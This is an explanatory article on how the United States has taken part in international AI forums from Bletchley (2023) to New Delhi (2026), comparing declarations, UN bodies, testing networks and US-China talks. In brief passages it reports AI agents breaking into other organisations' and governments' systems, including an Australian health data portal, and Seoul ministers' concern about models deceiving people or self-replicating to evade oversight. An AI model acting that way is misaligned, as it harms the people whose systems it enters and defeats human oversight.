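# United States participation in international AI safety summits and forums

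## What are the international AI forums, and what makes one credible?

International AI forums are the recurring meetings, networks, panels and organisations through which governments work out how to govern AI. Most are recent. The United Kingdom held the first intergovernmental summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, and Geneva is due to host the next in June 2027. Over the same period, governments created a network of public testing institutes, two United Nations bodies, a Council of Europe treaty and, on China's initiative, a new organisation based in Shanghai. The United States is home to most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It takes part in some of these forums, declines to join others and sends junior officials to a few. Observers disagree about how much a forum is worth without US participation.

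The American position can look contradictory. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the New Delhi summit in February 2026. On 20 February he told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026; AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The summit's declaration came out late the next day, and Fortune (2026) reported that both the United States and China had endorsed it. In November, President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global AI rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*), about a week after his Treasury Secretary had announced a new AI dialogue with China.

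Part of the explanation is that the New Delhi declaration imposes no obligations. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), each of the seven thematic parts describes its initiative as "voluntary". Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding international rules and new governing bodies. That seems right, but if a signature commits a government to so little, it is not obvious what a forum gains by having it or loses without it.

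### The main forums

The forums differ most in who may join and in whether their output is binding. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established two bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, and excludes military AI from the remit of both. The testing institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, lists the network's ten members. Older documents use its previous name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* records that the members dropped that name in December 2025. The newest forum is the World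 AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports the signing of its founding agreement.

| Forum | Founded | Who may join | Does its output bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | November 2023 | Governments, companies and others at the host's invitation | No. Declarations are voluntary |
| International Network | November 2024 | Government bodies; members come from nine countries and the EU | No. Technical guidance on testing AI |
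| UN Panel (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) | August 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity; the General Assembly appoints them | No. One "non-prescriptive" summary report a year |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | August 2025; first full session July 2026 | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | No. A summary by the two co-chairs |
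| G7 and OECD work | 2019 (OECD AI Principles); 2023 (G7 Hiroshima AI Process) | G7 members; OECD members and other states that adhere to the principles; AI developers may submit reports | No. Principles, a voluntary code of conduct and a reporting framework |
| Council of Europe AI convention | September 2024 (opening for signature) | Council members, the EU, states that helped negotiate it, others by invitation | Yes, for states that ratify it |
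| WAICO | July 2026 (signing of the agreement) | 29 founding members, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan | The aims that Xinhua reports are general and include no duties for AI developers |

Only the Council of Europe convention clearly creates legal duties concerning AI. Everything else in the table relies on persuasion, information sharing or the embarrassment a government might feel at ignoring what it endorsed. A comparison of these forums should therefore look at what governments do inside them rather than count binding agreements.

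### Levels of participation

Attendance is the lowest level of participation in a forum, because a government can attend and commit itself to almost nothing. At the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser from Kratsios's office, delivered the American remarks. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) class this as working-level participation. The United States was represented, but no one there could have promised much on its behalf.

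Sending ministers or other senior officials goes further, because they can make decisions and their time is scarce. Kratsios took two under secretaries, from the State and Commerce departments, and Ambassador Sergio Gor to New Delhi, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement in person.

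Signing is the next level. The United States endorsed the New Delhi text, along with 89 other states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The seniority of a delegation is a poor predictor of whether the United States will sign. Vice President JD Vance spoke at the 2025 Paris summit, but the United States then declined to join the statement there. It endorsed the New Delhi text after sending a less senior delegation.

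Governments sign agreements more readily than they provide money. When the General Assembly created its two AI bodies, it asked the UN to staff them "within existing resources" and encouraged states and private donors to contribute voluntarily. The United States has put funds into its own initiative, Pax Silica, which the State Department runs to address supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the department invited bids for an expected three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs.

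The highest level is carrying out what the members agreed, and the best American example comes from the International Network. In December 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST office that used to be the US AI Safety Institute, hosted the Network's members in San Diego to look for common ground on automated evaluations, the software-run tests that measure what an AI model can do. The Network published a list of shared practices and open questions in February 2026, and by its July meeting in Seoul it had completed a first guidance document for outside evaluators. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from AISI, the Network's British member, that document builds on existing publications, most notably one from NIST. American officials thus did much of the groundwork, under an administration that rejects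 global governance. NIST says CAISI takes part to advance US interests and to promote practices that reflect American values. The guidance is voluntary, but the United States has probably done more in this small technical network than it did by endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which got far more attention.

### Three parts of credibility

People who call a forum credible may mean that its reports are accurate, that it has a right to speak, or that its members will do what they say. Arguments about American participation often go wrong because one side is thinking about accuracy and the other about whether members will keep their word.

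Research on environmental science and policy offers a way to separate these. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues examined why decision-makers use some scientific advice and ignore the rest, looking at water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They argued that advice tends to have an effect when its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. The group's better-known journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), made the same case in shorter form.

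They introduce the three terms through an example that starts with one scientist advising one official. The advice is salient if it bears on a choice the official really faces and arrives in time to matter. If a second scientist disagrees with the first, the official has to decide whom to believe. That depends on credibility, which is whether the information meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. When more officials with different interests are involved, they will want to know who chose the questions, who took part and whether anyone considered their concerns. Legitimacy is their judgement that the process was unbiased and fair.

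All three are judgements that an audience makes, so one government may trust a report that another doubts. Cash and colleagues also observe that many users cannot check the science themselves. They judge it instead by how the experts worked, who the experts were and the record of the organisations involved. If a government boycotts a scientific panel, some readers will therefore trust the panel's evidence less because a familiar name is missing, even though the evidence may be just as good.

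Strength in two of the attributes does not make up for weakness in the third. One of their examples is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, an international review of biodiversity science. Its main intended readers, the parties to the UN biodiversity convention, largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions the assessors had chosen. A body also cannot simply raise all three attributes together. Bringing in more participants makes a process fairer but can make the science look political. Keeping politicians out protects the science but makes the experts more likely to answer questions that nobody in government is asking.

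The scheme needs some adjustment before it fits AI forums, and it has stood adjustment before: *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, for instance, uses it under the labels quality, relevance and legitimacy. Cash and colleagues were writing about information. Several of the AI forums also produce promises, and a promise can be relevant, well informed and fairly negotiated and still come to nothing because the governments that made it do not control the activity in question. Salience does not pick out that kind of failure. For AI forums, then, the three parts of credibility are better drawn as follows:

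- **Scientific credibility** is whether informed readers accept a forum's factual findings as sound. This is close to what Cash and colleagues call simply credibility.
- **Legitimacy** is whether those affected accept that a forum has the right to speak or decide. It takes in the fairness of the process, and goes beyond it to the forum's authority.
- **Capacity to deliver** is whether a forum's members control enough of the activity to carry out what they agree. It replaces salience.

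The replacement has a drawback, since a forum can still waste its time on irrelevant questions. But that failure depends mostly on the agenda, while capacity to deliver depends directly on who the members are. The three parts also matter more in some forums than in others. The UN Panel undertakes only to produce reports, so it would be odd to mark it down for being unable to enforce anything. The ability to enforce matters more for a summit at which governments promise to make AI companies test their models.

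Whether members control enough of the activity depends largely on the frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are current examples. A company that only builds products on someone else's model doesn't qualify, and a frontier developer that stops advancing for a year or two no longer does. The US government uses a related category for models instead of companies. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 provides for "covered frontier models", which officials designate through a classified process, so outsiders cannot check exactly what qualifies.

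A forum's coverage is the share of frontier AI activity that falls under its members' jurisdiction. A forum needs high coverage to have the capacity to deliver. High coverage is not sufficient, because a government may have jurisdiction over a company but no law that requires the company to do what the forum agreed.

### A universal forum and a two-state one

The Global Dialogue and the new talks between the United States and China show how widely a forum's legitimacy can differ from its capacity to deliver. Every UN member state can take part in the Dialogue on formally equal terms, which gives it a stronger claim to speak for those affected by AI than any other forum in the table. Its results so far are modest. The first cycle ended with an 18-page summary by the co-chairs, and the co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, will have to look for "common understandings" among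 governments. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the broad membership that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes progress difficult, because the more countries have to agree, the harder it is to get past the lowest common denominator. Even if they agreed on something substantial, most of them would have little means of carrying it out. The United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for 15%, according to UN Panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues.

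After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold their own talks, which the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were setting up a direct line to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. By the UN Panel's figures, a dialogue between these two governments covers about nine-tenths of the computing power.

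No country other than the US and China has a say in their planned AI incident channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions a case in which, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) broke into a government health data portal. The channel is meant for incidents like this, but Australia, the country affected, has no seat in it.

The two governments do not yet have a working system either, despite their high coverage and their means to deliver one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each side would first need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the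 most the relationship allows.

A forum's scientific credibility can also differ from its other kinds of credibility. The United States and China could exchange accurate warnings in private, but they would convince no one else because no one else could check them. The ten members of the International Network can publish testing guidance that specialists everywhere accept as sound, even though most governments had no part in writing it.

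## How has US participation in the AI summits changed?

The United States has attended all four AI summits and endorsed the main declaration at every one except Paris. However, its purpose in attending changed completely between Bletchley in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026, and governments promised much less in New Delhi than they had at Bletchley.

### Bletchley, November 2023

The UK government held the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States. On 1 November, the day governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration, she gave a speech at the US embassy in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), in which she said she would join the summit the next day.

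The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentionally or not. They singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and worried about losing control of systems that nobody fully understands. They also said that companies building frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing.

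The governments committed themselves to less. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop domestic policies that reflect those risks, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. The only dated item in the text is an intention to meet again in 2024, and the text includes no way to check whether anyone followed through.

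The United States and the United Kingdom each announced an AI safety institute. *The AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, treats these announcements as more tangible than the declaration. The American institute is now called CAISI.

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group met and reached an understanding about testing. The chair's statement, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists leaders from ten countries and the EU, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The United States was in this group, but China, which had joined the broader Bletchley declaration, was not.

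### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second meeting as a "mini summit", with a leaders' session by video on 21 May and a ministers' session in person the next day. Harris represented the United States at the leaders' session, according to The Washington Times (2024). American officials also attended the ministers' session.

The Seoul summit produced three government texts, which appear in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Leaders agreed to a declaration and an annexed statement on AI safety science, and ministers agreed to a longer statement. The United States joined all three, while China joined none. The participants in the leaders' group were the same ten countries and the EU that the Bletchley testing statement had named.

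China is absent from the leaders' texts because, as CSIS notes, the hosts invited it only to the ministers' session. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2024) lists China among that session's main participants. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement. Of the 20 governments on the official participants list in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), only China did not sign.

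The Seoul ministers went into more detail than any other group of governments in the series. They described two kinds of AI capability that could pose severe risks: helping non-state actors develop chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or self-replicating without permission. They planned to define thresholds above which these risks would be severe without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They also recognised a growing role for themselves in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". This applied to the United States more than to any other signatory, because most of the relevant companies were American.

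In the annex to their Seoul statement, leaders said they aimed to build an international network to advance the science of AI safety. As the summit opened, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategy for the American institute and announced a plan for a global network of such institutes, with a meeting in the United States to follow, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. The International Network began work that November. Seoul was smaller than Bletchley and got less press, but it was probably the high point of American participation in the series, because the United States signed everything, proposed the main follow-up and then carried it out.

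### Paris, February 2025

France and India co-hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February, three weeks after President Trump took office. He sent Vice President JD Vance, a representative of the same rank as before, but the American message had changed. A year earlier, an American vice president had used the summit to support work on AI safety, whereas Vance argued that governments were worrying about the wrong thing. Kratsios later summarised Vance's speech as an attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", and Brookings quotes Vance's phrase "hand-wringing about safety".

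Fifty-eight countries, including China, France and India, signed the closing statement on the day, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The EU and the African Union Commission also signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The signatories called for stronger AI governance through a "global dialogue", wider access to the technology and action against "market concentration". They also wanted AI to be sustainable for people and the planet, so the summit set up an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition on sustainable AI that includes large companies.

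French officials told CSIS in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, that safety would be one of five topics at the Paris summit, so the thinner treatment of safety there can't be credited to or blamed on the new administration.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Kratsios, who led the American delegation in New Delhi, ranked below the two vice presidents who had attended earlier summits, but he offered other countries much more. His announcements all supported the American AI Exports Program, which helps foreign buyers obtain American chips, cloud services and models as a package. Under a National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department will include partner countries' leading AI companies in those packages. A Tech Corps within the Peace Corps will send technically skilled volunteers to help public services use the systems. The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank, and several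 other US agencies are adding finance programmes for countries that cannot easily pay.

The last announcement was an initiative on standards for AI agents, which the White House attributes to NIST and CAISI. CAISI began as the US contribution to the Bletchley summit, but in New Delhi its work was included in an export drive. That work is no less useful as a result, and secure standards for agents are still a safety matter. But Kratsios mainly offered other governments help buying powerful models, whereas a US official at Bletchley had offered help testing them.

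Kratsios tied the offer to sovereignty, telling governments that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best available technology for their own people, and that no country can realistically build all of it alone. He described the UN's Global Dialogue as one of several forums with "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and leaves developing countries outside the AI economy.

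The declaration gave him little to object to. Its signatories "take note of" seven initiatives or documents, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a playbook on training workers, and they "recognize" a few more. Beyond that, they plan only to foster "shared understanding" of how AI can serve humanity and to continue cooperating. The words "safety", "risk" and "governance" do not appear in the text. The New Delhi signatories thought it important to understand "potential security aspects", whereas the Bletchley signatories had written of catastrophic harm. The think tank IAPS, in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, also points out that the declaration does not mention frontier AI, although company heads at the same event were predicting human-level AI within a few years.

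Reports differ on how many governments endorsed the text, mainly because India kept adding names. Its first count, on 21 February, was 88. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke this down into 86 countries and two organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs adds Colombia and has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. An older copy, the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has 89.

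Ninety countries and two organisations is therefore the figure to use. The "more than 80" in MeriTalk, a news outlet covering US government technology, is correct but imprecise. The headline of The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) contradicts the official figure of 88 in the article. A total of 75 would be lower than even India's first count.

China is on the same list, so it endorsed the declaration on the same terms as everyone else, but its presence at the event was modest. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led a smaller delegation than China had sent to Paris, and IAPS counted fewer speeches and announcements. This may simply be because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

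### The United States and China at the four summits

| Summit | US attendance | US signature | Chinese attendance | Chinese signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Yes. Vice President Harris | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not part of the second-day statement on testing |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Yes. Harris by video, officials in person | Yes, all three texts | Ministers' session only | No |
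| Paris, February 2025 | Yes. Vice President Vance | No | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Yes. Kratsios, White House science office | Yes | Yes. Vice Minister Chen | Yes |

The United States and China, which control most of the world's AI computing power, have endorsed the same summit declaration only twice, at Bletchley and in New Delhi. Governments were most willing to discuss catastrophic risk together at Bletchley and least willing in New Delhi. The United States also signed the more detailed safety language at Seoul, but China did not. The New Delhi declaration includes both countries, as Bletchley's did, but its signatories agreed to very little.

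### Did the word "voluntary" make the difference?

The same US administration refused to endorse the Paris statement but endorsed the New Delhi one a year later. A common explanation is that the New Delhi statement was voluntary and non-binding. The short document uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times.

Legal status cannot explain which of the four summit texts the United States signed, because none of them was binding. EU member states had to approve the EU's endorsement of the Paris statement beforehand, and they did so unanimously on 6 February 2025. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), the notice of that vote, describes the statement as an "NBI", the Council's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument. The Bletchley and Seoul texts also created no legal duties, and the United States signed both under Biden even though neither contains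 the word "voluntary".

A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Nonbinding promises sometimes lead to new institutions. In Seoul, leaders wrote down an ambition to build a network, and it existed six months later. An administration that distrusts international bodies could reasonably want to rule that out in advance, and the New Delhi text comes close to doing so. Its drafters labelled nearly every initiative voluntary and chose less committal verbs. Governments "resolved" to do four separate things at Bletchley, but the New Delhi text does not use that verb for any action.

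EU governments received an almost identical draft of the declaration, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), on 10 February, more than a week before the summit's plenary. It already contained the "voluntary and non-binding" phrases, so the wording was not a last-minute concession to Kratsios. The draft is labelled "revised", however, so India may have adjusted an earlier version with Washington in mind.

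The two texts differ more in subject matter than in legal force. The table below compares the phrases that differ most.

| Subject | Paris, which the US declined | New Delhi, which the US endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of AI governments want | "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" |
| International cooperation | Stronger governance through a "global dialogue" | "shared understanding, while respecting national sovereignty" |
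| Companies | A warning against "market concentration" | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Environment | "Sustainable" AI "for People and the Planet" | "energy efficient" AI that "may expand access" |

Each Paris phrase concerns something the administration has since criticised or has an interest in defending. In New Delhi, Kratsios called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for centralised control. The Indian text presents energy efficiency as a way of getting AI to more people, as an exporter might. A warning about market concentration applies mostly to American companies, and Kratsios boasted in the same speech that the largest of them are each worth more than the whole FTSE 100. MeriTalk similarly sees the clause on industry-led measures as matching the administration's own positions.

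The Paris signatories also accepted that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies", according to the copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), which weakens the contrast on sovereignty. Concern about military uses cannot explain the US refusal to sign, because the same copy opens with a note limiting the statement to civil AI, as at earlier summits.

In Paris, the Trump administration declined language that the Biden administration had already signed. The Bletchley signatories had resolved to sustain "an inclusive global dialogue", and the leaders in Seoul had wanted to promote gender diversity and environmentally sustainable technology. The main change between Seoul and Paris was the government in Washington, and the new government signed only when it was offered a different kind of text. The change of government does not explain why the United Kingdom, which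 did not share Trump's politics, also declined the Paris statement and later endorsed the New Delhi one.

The voluntary label probably helped, but the subject matter most likely decided the outcome. Circumstances probably mattered too. In Paris, a new administration wanted to show a break with its predecessor, and refusing to sign was an easy way to do it. By New Delhi, it had an export programme to promote, and rejecting the host's declaration would have been a poor way to win customers in a market as large as India's. Two cases are too few to separate these causes with much confidence.

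### From safety to impact

The summits' names reflect the change in agenda. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, and Seoul dropped the word "safety" from its title. Paris was the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. The agenda began to widen in Seoul, where the hosts described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals. CSIS saw some merit in the complaint that the wider agenda diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. By New Delhi the main subject was how to spread AI and use it for development. Companies also made milder commitments in New Delhi than in Seoul.

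Kratsios welcomed this shift but suspected it was mostly "cosmetic". The declarations suggest that the change he wanted was larger than he thought. In an earlier text, governments discussed models that evade human control, while a later one does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". The United States did not start this trend, which was under way in 2024 with American support. After January 2025, it pushed in the direction the hosts were already going.

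Attendance grew over the same period, though not steadily. Bletchley had 28 countries and the EU, and the official list for Seoul has 20 governments. The Paris organisers reported participants from more than 100 countries, and about 118 countries took part in New Delhi, according to The Pioneer. The format changed even more. The first summit was closed to the public, while India admitted 300,000 people to an event that Brookings thought was more like a trade show than a policy conference. An American delegation with products to sell fitted in easily there, though it would have looked out of place at Bletchley.

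### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The event is called the Geneva AI Summit, a name that no longer includes a descriptive word. Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, announced the dates at the 2026 AI for Good summit, an annual event run by the UN's International Telecommunication Union. According to NDTV (2026), the Geneva summit has two priorities, AI as a driver of prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Swiss government set out the broad outline in August 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026).

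The first priority would suit Washington, and the second could be adapted to suit it. The setting is more likely to cause trouble. The summit will run back to back with AI for Good, and Rosti said that Switzerland wants to strengthen global AI governance through "stable and effective processes for international dialogue". This goal is close to the part of the Paris statement that the United States would not sign, and Kratsios has since singled out a UN dialogue for criticism.

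The United States seems likely to send some kind of delegation to the Swiss summit, since it has attended every summit so far, including the one whose statement it refused to sign. Whether it will sign a statement there is harder to predict. It probably will if the Swiss follow the Indian model, which put national sovereignty in the preamble and described each initiative as "voluntary". A signature is less likely if the Swiss want governments to return to the thresholds and outside evaluations of Seoul, which the Biden administration signed up to and the Trump administration has shown no wish to revive at a summit.

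## Why does Washington reject UN-led AI governance, and what does it join instead?

The Trump administration gives four reasons for rejecting a UN role in governing AI: the UN is exceeding its mandate, slow international bodies would hold back useful technology, rivals such as China would gain a say over American companies, and governments should choose their own rules. A dislike of binding rules doesn't explain its objection to the UN's AI bodies, because they cannot bind anyone. The administration still works with other governments. In 2026 it expanded its own supply-chain initiative to 24 signatories, persuaded G20 ministers to back American principles on regulation, and agreed to regular talks with China.

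### From sponsor to opponent

In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States led a General Assembly resolution on AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* counts this among several steps in which Washington accepted a role for international institutions. Some of those steps date from Trump's first term, when his administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, welcomed a similar G20 text and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Washington's outright opposition began only in his second term.

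Washington's rejection of UN-led AI governance did not begin on Trump's first day back in office. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The UN's press record of that meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, contains no American objection to the AI resolution, and the EU's speaker welcomed the consensus on it. American diplomats did object to a different text that day, on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. They demanded a vote on it and cast the only vote against.

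The American position was much harder a month later, when Kratsios told the Security Council on 24 September that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary from the Lexington Institute, took this to mean that the UN would never dictate American AI policy. CSIS notes that American officials had not explicitly rejected global governance when they declined to sign the Paris statement that February. The UN launched the Global Dialogue on 25 September without the United States.

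On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's 40 experts from a list recommended by the Secretary-General, António Guterres. The United States requested a recorded vote, and the appointments passed by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the expert had close links to Russian state institutions. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. However, 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position, so the vote does not show worldwide opposition to the US position.

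Earlier in the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the Joint Inspection Unit without a vote. The Unit is an independent external body that inspects and evaluates the UN system. The United States was still taking part in other UN business while it objected to the Panel.

In February the American representative had also called the Global Dialogue an overreach, but the United States spoke at its first session in July. More than 170 countries were represented, according to *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Katie Strickland, the White House adviser who gave the American remarks, talked about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. According to a participant's summary from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026), she also described AI as a new industry that would bring large benefits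 if countries adopted it widely. On these accounts, she mostly promoted the technology and did not repeat the February criticism.

### Is AI outside the UN's mandate?

Lauren Lovelace, who spoke for the United States in February, called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The design of the bodies gives her some support, because the Assembly excluded military AI from both, and that is the part of the subject closest to the UN's main job.

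But AI clearly affects the missions that Lovelace listed. The United Nations transcript of the September debate shows that Guterres assumed AI would influence international peace and security and asked how governments would shape that influence. The Panel's first report covers seven areas, including human rights. The Panel also summarises research rather than regulating AI, and its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

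This reply is more convincing for the Panel than for the Dialogue. The UN advisory body that proposed a regular dialogue in 2024 wanted it to work towards a multilateral framework for governing AI, and Guterres opened the first session by calling for a global governance system. Kratsios wrote in September 2026 that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", an outcome that senior UN figures openly hope for but are still very far from achieving.

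The mandate argument may also have little to do with AI. When the United States opposed the resolution on the Commonwealth of Independent States, its representative complained that such texts distract the UN from peace and security. Lovelace said almost the same thing six months later. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) places the AI policy within a broader retreat, noting that Trump has told officials to leave several international bodies and cut funding to others. An administration that wants a smaller UN would probably have objected to a new UN body on almost any subject.

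### Would slow bodies hold back useful technology?

AFP quoted Kratsios arguing in New Delhi that AI cannot improve people's lives "if it is subject to bureaucracies and centralised control". The UN process is slow. The advisory body recommended a panel and a dialogue in September 2024, and governments held the first Dialogue session 22 months later, in July 2026. The Panel's report, as Tanner and colleagues summarise it, estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months. At that pace, it doubled between three and five times in those 22 months.

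However, a slow body without powers can't hold much back. No company is known to have delayed a model because of the Panel or the Dialogue. The clearest government restriction on American models in 2026 came from Washington, which briefly used export controls to block foreign access to models from Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. So far, the American government has done more than the UN to keep useful AI from people who want it.

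Supporters of the Dialogue also think it could help companies. Guterres listed "aligning rules, reducing barriers" among its goals, and an exporter would generally prefer one set of requirements to dozens. Nobody has measured either this benefit or the harm that Kratsios predicts. His argument is about what UN bodies might become if they acquired powers they do not have.

### Would rivals gain a say over American companies?

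In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration complained that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that the Chinese Communist Party increasingly influences them. One of the plan's policy actions is to counter Chinese influence in these bodies.

China's conduct at the UN gives the administration reason to worry. At the September 2025 debate, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS takes to mean American export controls, and called for norms and standards developed by international consensus. Most frontier developers are in the United States and most other countries have none, so such a consensus could easily work against the United States. Other governments also worry about rivals' influence, as Ukraine's complaint about the Russian nominee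 shows.

Opposing these bodies from a distance may not reduce China's influence. CSIS argues that Washington is leaving a leadership vacuum that China seems ready to fill. The Assembly appointed the Panel despite the American vote against it, and two weeks after the first Dialogue session, 29 countries signed the agreement to create WAICO at a conference hosted by China. That doesn't prove the American absence helped China, because WAICO might have attracted the same members anyway, and CSIS describes the results of China's heavy investment in technical standards bodies as mixed. But countering Chinese influence in a forum normally requires sending people with the authority to negotiate, and Washington has sent very few.

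### Should each government choose its own rules?

Lovelace raised the American objection "with sovereignty in mind". In September 2025 Washington had also argued that the UN was the wrong place to manage AI and that countries should control their own policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Many developing countries also stressed sovereignty when the Assembly created the two bodies, but they drew the opposite conclusion. A government with no frontier developer on its territory has little influence over how a company in California trains its models, whatever laws it passes, so a seat in a forum may give it more control over its own affairs. Spain's representative made a related point after the February vote, saying that AI requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself".

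This disagreement is partly about facts, and events in 2026 supported Spain's position. AI agents broke into other companies' systems and, in the Australian case, those of another country's government. National rules alone cannot deal with an incident that starts in one country and does its damage in another. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, cited a wave of such attacks when she asked for close international coordination at a G20 meeting in September, according to the Greek technology outlet InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026).

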